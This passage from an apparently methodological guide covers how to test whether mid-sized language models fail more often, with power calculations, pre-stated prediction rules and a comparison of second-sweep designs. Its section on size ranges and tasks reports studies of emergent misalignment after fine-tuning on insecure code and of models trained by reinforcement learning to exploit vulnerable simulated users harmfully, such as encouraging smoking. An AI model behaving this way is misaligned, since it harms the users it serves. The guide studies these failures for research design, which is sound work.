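*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) does something similar for a straight-line trend in very small neural networks. It says that an R² below 0.9, or errors around the line that rise and fall systematically, would count against the trend. The second condition is useful because a line can fit well overall and still miss a hump, but it would be easier to check if the paper defined "systematic" in numbers.

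"Flat" needs a tolerance even more. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equivalence, since a small enough test finds no differences at all. To call two sizes flat within a margin m, a researcher needs roughly

items = 8.6 × (share of items on which the models disagree) / m².

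The factor of 8.6 gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero. Singh's formula uses 6.2 instead, which lowers the chance to about 60%. The 3B and 7B models disagree on 18% of questions, so a margin of 2 points needs about 3,900 items. With 500 items, the smallest margin that gives the same 80% chance is about 5.6 points, and the measured difference of 2.8 points was too large to confirm equivalence even within that margin.

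### Is description too timid?

Most people who have to choose a model are choosing among released ones, and the descriptive report gives them the information they need for that, even though it covers only four models on one test and can't tell them whether bigger is safer in general. For example, someone who expects 10,000 similar trap questions a day can estimate that the 14B would produce about 920 more failures a day than the 7B, with an interval of roughly 500 to 1,350. The estimate is the same whether size or fine-tuning caused the difference.

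Reporting failure rates on two kinds of question lets readers weigh the trade-off between model sizes. At their best overall settings, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 40% of Roig's trap questions and 70B to 53%, but the 8B failed on 33% of questions about facts in a single document, compared with 10% for the 70B. If all failures are equally bad, the 70B is the better choice unless more than 64% of the questions are trap questions, which have no answer in the documents. If a fabrication is three times as bad as a missed fact, the threshold drops to 37%.

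The report can also justify extra checks on one model, or a retest before someone upgrades from the 7B to the 14B. It can't show whether training a larger model would reduce failures, and it is little help to a buyer considering the untested 120B.

The tested model with the lowest failure rate will probably fail slightly more often than measured, because part of its lead is usually due to luck. Heron 2's 3B had the lowest rate, at 18.0%, but it isn't clearly better than the 7B or the 32B, so a buyer could reasonably choose among those three on price or speed.

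## Designing a second sweep

A second sweep tests a peak only if the peak could fail to appear, so the researcher has to decide what would count as no peak before seeing any new results. The sweep should also change something that could have produced the first peak by itself, such as the questions or the model family.

### Writing the rule first

In the invented Heron 2 family, the 14B model failed on 30.0% of trap questions, about 9 points more than the 7B and the 32B. "Mid-sized models fail more" is too vague to test, because almost any new result could fit it. A usable prediction names the models, the comparison and the rule:

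> The Heron 2 14B will fail on more of 1,250 new trap questions than either the 7B or the 32B. The prediction holds if the 95% intervals for both paired differences (14B minus 7B and 14B minus 32B) lie entirely above zero. It fails if either interval has a lower end at or below zero and an upper end below 5 points. Any other result is indeterminate.

Five points is the smallest peak this researcher would care about. Planning for 5 points instead of the measured 9 is sensible because a peak noticed for its height usually shrinks on new items. The rule also needs the upper limit, because without it a true difference of zero would nearly always count as indeterminate, and the prediction could hardly ever fail. Gemma 3's peak fails this rule on the existing data, since the interval for the drop from 12B to 27B runs from about −1.3 to 3.5 points.

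The two comparisons don't need a stricter threshold, because the prediction is supported only if both succeed. The researcher should also write down the denominator, the prompt, the precision, how empty replies count and the number of items. Someone who keeps adding items until an interval excludes zero will find false peaks more often than the 5% level suggests.

The procedure is worth trying on a case with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a size sweep, the researcher could run the 7B twice and treat the second set of answers as if they came from the 14B. A clear difference between the two sets would probably mean a fault in the scoring or the intervals.

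A fixed rule can also fail to give an answer. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied when a signal inside a model becomes usable for steering its output, using six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B at eight points in training. Xun fixed a decision tree in advance. One branch tested whether the signal becomes usable at an earlier or later training step as models grow, and the slope was +0.24 with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. Another took a majority vote of the six sizes, which split three to three. Both verdicts were "indeterminate", so under the rules the paper could not claim a scaling law. The rules also prohibited lowering a threshold, switching measures or adding seeds afterwards.

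This was disciplined, but the rule had weaknesses that a planner can avoid. An even number of votes can tie. One size passed because its interval ended 5.8 trillionths below zero, a margin no reader would find meaningful. Xun anticipates the objection that six sizes give too little power, and replies that the paper reports its intervals and that its other findings don't rest on six points. That is fair, but the interval is wide enough to allow a trend in either direction. A power calculation beforehand might have shown that only a steep trend could produce a verdict.

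### How many items

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on separate sets of items, the number of items needed per size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To tell 30% from 25%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

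Halving the gap roughly quadruples this number. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and n rises to about 1,670. 90% power is the better target for a peak, because the sweep has to detect two gaps. With 80% power for each gap, the chance of detecting both could be as low as 60%, but with 90% power for each, it is at least 80%.

Pairing usually reduces the number. If all the sizes answer the same items, the formula becomes

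n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the gap and d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two models fails. For a 5-point gap:

| Items on which the models disagree | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40% (what unrelated failures at 30% and 25% would give) | 1,250 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 24% | 740 |
| 15% | 460 |

The Heron 2 7B and 14B disagreed on 24% of items, so 1,250 new questions would give about 95% power for that pair. A researcher without a first sweep has to guess the disagreement rate, d, and the unpaired figure is a reasonable default. All these question counts assume that the items are unrelated, and related items would require more questions.

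When new questions are hard to write, averaging many answers to each existing question can help, since Wang found that variation among answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

### What each design rules out

The table compares the main designs for a second sweep when the first covered three model sizes and the middle one had the highest failure rate. The costs are based on 1,250 items per model and one answer per item.

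| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, same three models | luck in the first set of questions | why the models differ | 3,750 |
| Two more sizes | a bump confined to one odd model | training differences between sizes | 2,500 |
| Second family, three sizes | a quirk of one developer's models | habits that developers share | 3,750 |
| Second precision at every size | an effect of quantisation | differences in training | 3,750 |
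| Second release at every size | a quirk of one release | practices the developer kept | 3,750 |
| Eight earlier checkpoints at every size | a difference in the amount of pretraining | effects of fine-tuning | 30,000 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | most recipe differences | whether chat models behave the same way | 10,000 |

The obvious choice is to test more sizes, if the developer has released them. If the 14B is simply an odd model, a 10B and a 20B from the same family should fail about as often as the 7B and 32B. If size is responsible, they would probably fail more often than those two. Results from sizes above the largest one tested show whether the fall continues, and they can serve as held-out points for any fitted curve.

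A second precision is worth testing only if the first sweep used quantised models or mixed precisions. A second release is informative but often doesn't cover every size. For example, Roig's Llama results include two releases only at 70B, so they can't show whether a later release has its own peak.

It is hard to say in advance where the peak should be in a second family. Peaks have appeared at 12B in one family and 70B in another, so requiring the same parameter count would be too strict. But choosing the middle size with the highest failure rate after seeing the results makes it more likely that the peak is due to chance. A family with three sizes avoids this problem because it has only one middle size. With more sizes, the researcher can use half the items to choose the peak and the other half to test it.

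The researcher should use the same items, prompt and scoring for every model family. If the test setup changes along with the family, a failed replication is harder to interpret than a successful one. The setup did change in the CommonsenseQA comparison by Lourie and colleagues.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, let a researcher hold size fixed and vary the amount of training. This is useful when the developer trained the larger models on more text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model across several families. An intermediate checkpoint isn't quite the same as a finished model trained on less text, because the developer normally lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. Xun found that one public copy of Pythia 2.8B had identical weights under different checkpoint labels, and recommends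 comparing a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) for every checkpoint. Xun's whole grid took about 240 hours on a machine with two A100 chips, so this design is practical for small models.

### The range of sizes and the choice of task

A sweep's conclusion can depend on the range of model sizes it covers. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They took 13 models from 4B to 671B parameters and fine-tuned one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. An AI judge scored each version's answers from 0 to 10 for alignment, and they measured the gap between the two versions' scores.

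Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and this gap, although their results table gives about 0.79 for all 13 models. They say that models above 200B drive the correlation, and the table strongly supports this. Among the nine models at or below 120B, the correlation is only about 0.32, which could easily be chance. A sweep that stopped at 120B would have found little sign of a size effect.

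The larger range doesn't settle the cause either. There are only four models at 200B or more, and GPT-4o's place among them rests on an outside estimate of its size. Models of the same size also differed greatly:

| Size | Model | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.74 |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.82 |
| 70B | Llama 3.1 | 1.53 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 Instruct | −0.02 |

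Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be explained by the two models with the largest gaps or by differences between model families. The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment, so a second sweep on this failure would have to decide in advance when to stop fine-tuning.

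A different task can reverse the result. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models from 0.5B to 14B by reinforcement learning, with a language model playing the users. Half the simulated users rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others, and recorded the largest gap during training.

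| Environment | Rank correlation between size and harmful exploitation |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice | +0.81 |
| General chatbot on political questions | +0.72 |

The advice and therapy environments are very similar, because both involve a user considering something harmful. To find out why their results differed, the researchers changed the advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to eliminate the positive correlation. The correlation approached the therapy result only after they also described the user as vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit safety cues but are also better at exploiting subtle ones.

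A single correlation of −0.84 also hides a peak in the therapy environment. Harmful exploitation by Qwen1.5 4B did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended higher than in both the smaller and larger models in its family. Stopping training halfway would have missed this peak. A prediction about "harmful advice" in general would therefore be poor, and testing a second task deserves nearly as much attention as testing a second family.

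### Model suites with one recipe

Some research groups train a range of sizes specifically for comparison and release everything.

| Suite | Sizes | Training runs per size | Training tokens | Chat versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 1 on each of two datasets | 300B at every size | no |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 | 300B at every size | no |
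| DataDecide | 14 sizes from 4M to 1B | 3, all complete only at 1B | 100 per parameter | no |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1 | 4.05T at 7B, 5.6T at 13B, 6.6T at 32B | yes |

Pythia is the best starting point for most size questions. EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints for each. It also trained a second copy of the suite on data with near-duplicates removed (*Pythia*). If failure rates peak at the same size in both copies, the peak is less likely to come from one unlucky training run, although two runs are still very few.

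PolyPythias has enough runs to measure directly how much results vary between random seeds, but its largest models have only 410M parameters, which van der Wal and colleagues list as a limitation. Many models this small do no better than guessing on hard tasks, so their results show no trend to study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* left out Pythia models below 410M for this reason.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) includes models trained on 25 datasets, so a researcher can check whether a peak survives a change of data. Its 14 model sizes are enough to test a curve with a break. But each model saw 100 tokens per parameter, so the suite can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data. The extra runs at smaller sizes ended after using a quarter of the 1B model's compute.

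At 1B parameters, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets. If other sizes varied as much, the gap between two sizes would have a standard error from this source alone of 2.8 points with one run per size, 1.6 with three and 0.9 with ten. Three runs per size might therefore be enough to detect a 5-point peak, but not a 2-point one. Most people can't train such a suite from scratch, since DataDecide took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, but they can download it for free.

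OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is open, but its training recipe varies with model size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports a different token count for each of the three larger sizes, and the 32B model uses a different form of attention, the component that relates tokens to one another. The peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 7B, 9 × 10⁻⁴ at 13B and 6 × 10⁻⁴ at 32B. If the failure rate also peaked at 13B, you couldn't tell whether size or learning rate was the cause. The newer family in *Olmo 3* (2025) has only two sizes, 7B and 32B, which is too few to show a peak.

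Unlike the other three suites, OLMo includes fine-tuned models. The others contain only base models, which may not show a peak that chat training creates. Eshuijs and colleagues found that, in the therapy environment, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation because of their safety training, not their size alone.

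Fine-tuning can also make a failure worse. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned models from seven lines of development, and reports that post-training amplifies a failure of cooperation between models. So finding no peak in Pythia is only weak evidence that chat models have none.

A researcher using OLMo 2 can look for the training stage at which a peak appears. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate releases of each size before fine-tuning, after training on example answers, after training on preference comparisons, and at the end. Testing these four stages at four sizes would take 20,000 answers. If the peak appeared only after the preference training, the researcher could look for a cause in that stage, though differences in pretraining could still affect how each size responded to it.

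### If only one more experiment is affordable

The best design for a second sweep depends on the largest remaining doubt about the first. Someone who can afford only one experiment should choose the first item on this list that applies.

1. **Match the precision and software.** If the peak and its neighbours ran under different conditions, rerun all three under the same ones, preferably on new items. This is a known fault with a cheap remedy, and a second family wouldn't repair it.
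2. **Test new items on the same three models.** This comes first if the peak emerged from a search through many tasks, or if either gap was only two or three standard errors. There is little point in looking for the peak elsewhere if it doesn't recur where someone first saw it.
3. **Test a second family.** This is the best choice for a peak that is already clear of the noise, because the most likely remaining explanation is something peculiar to one released model. It should have at least three sizes of chat model and use new items with the same prompt and scoring.
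4. **Test a second release or the stages of fine-tuning.** These help to locate a cause, so they are more useful once a second family has shown that there is something general to explain.
5. **Add sizes to the original family.** This is cheap where the models exist, but a training difference that produced the first peak may affect the new sizes too.
6. **Use a controlled suite.** It moves up to third place if the failure is one that base models can show, such as a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For fabrication or harmful compliance, a null result would say too little about chat models.

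Heron 2's four models all ran at 16 bits, and both gaps were more than four standard errors. If the researcher chose the trap questions before looking at any results, the money should go to testing a second model family.
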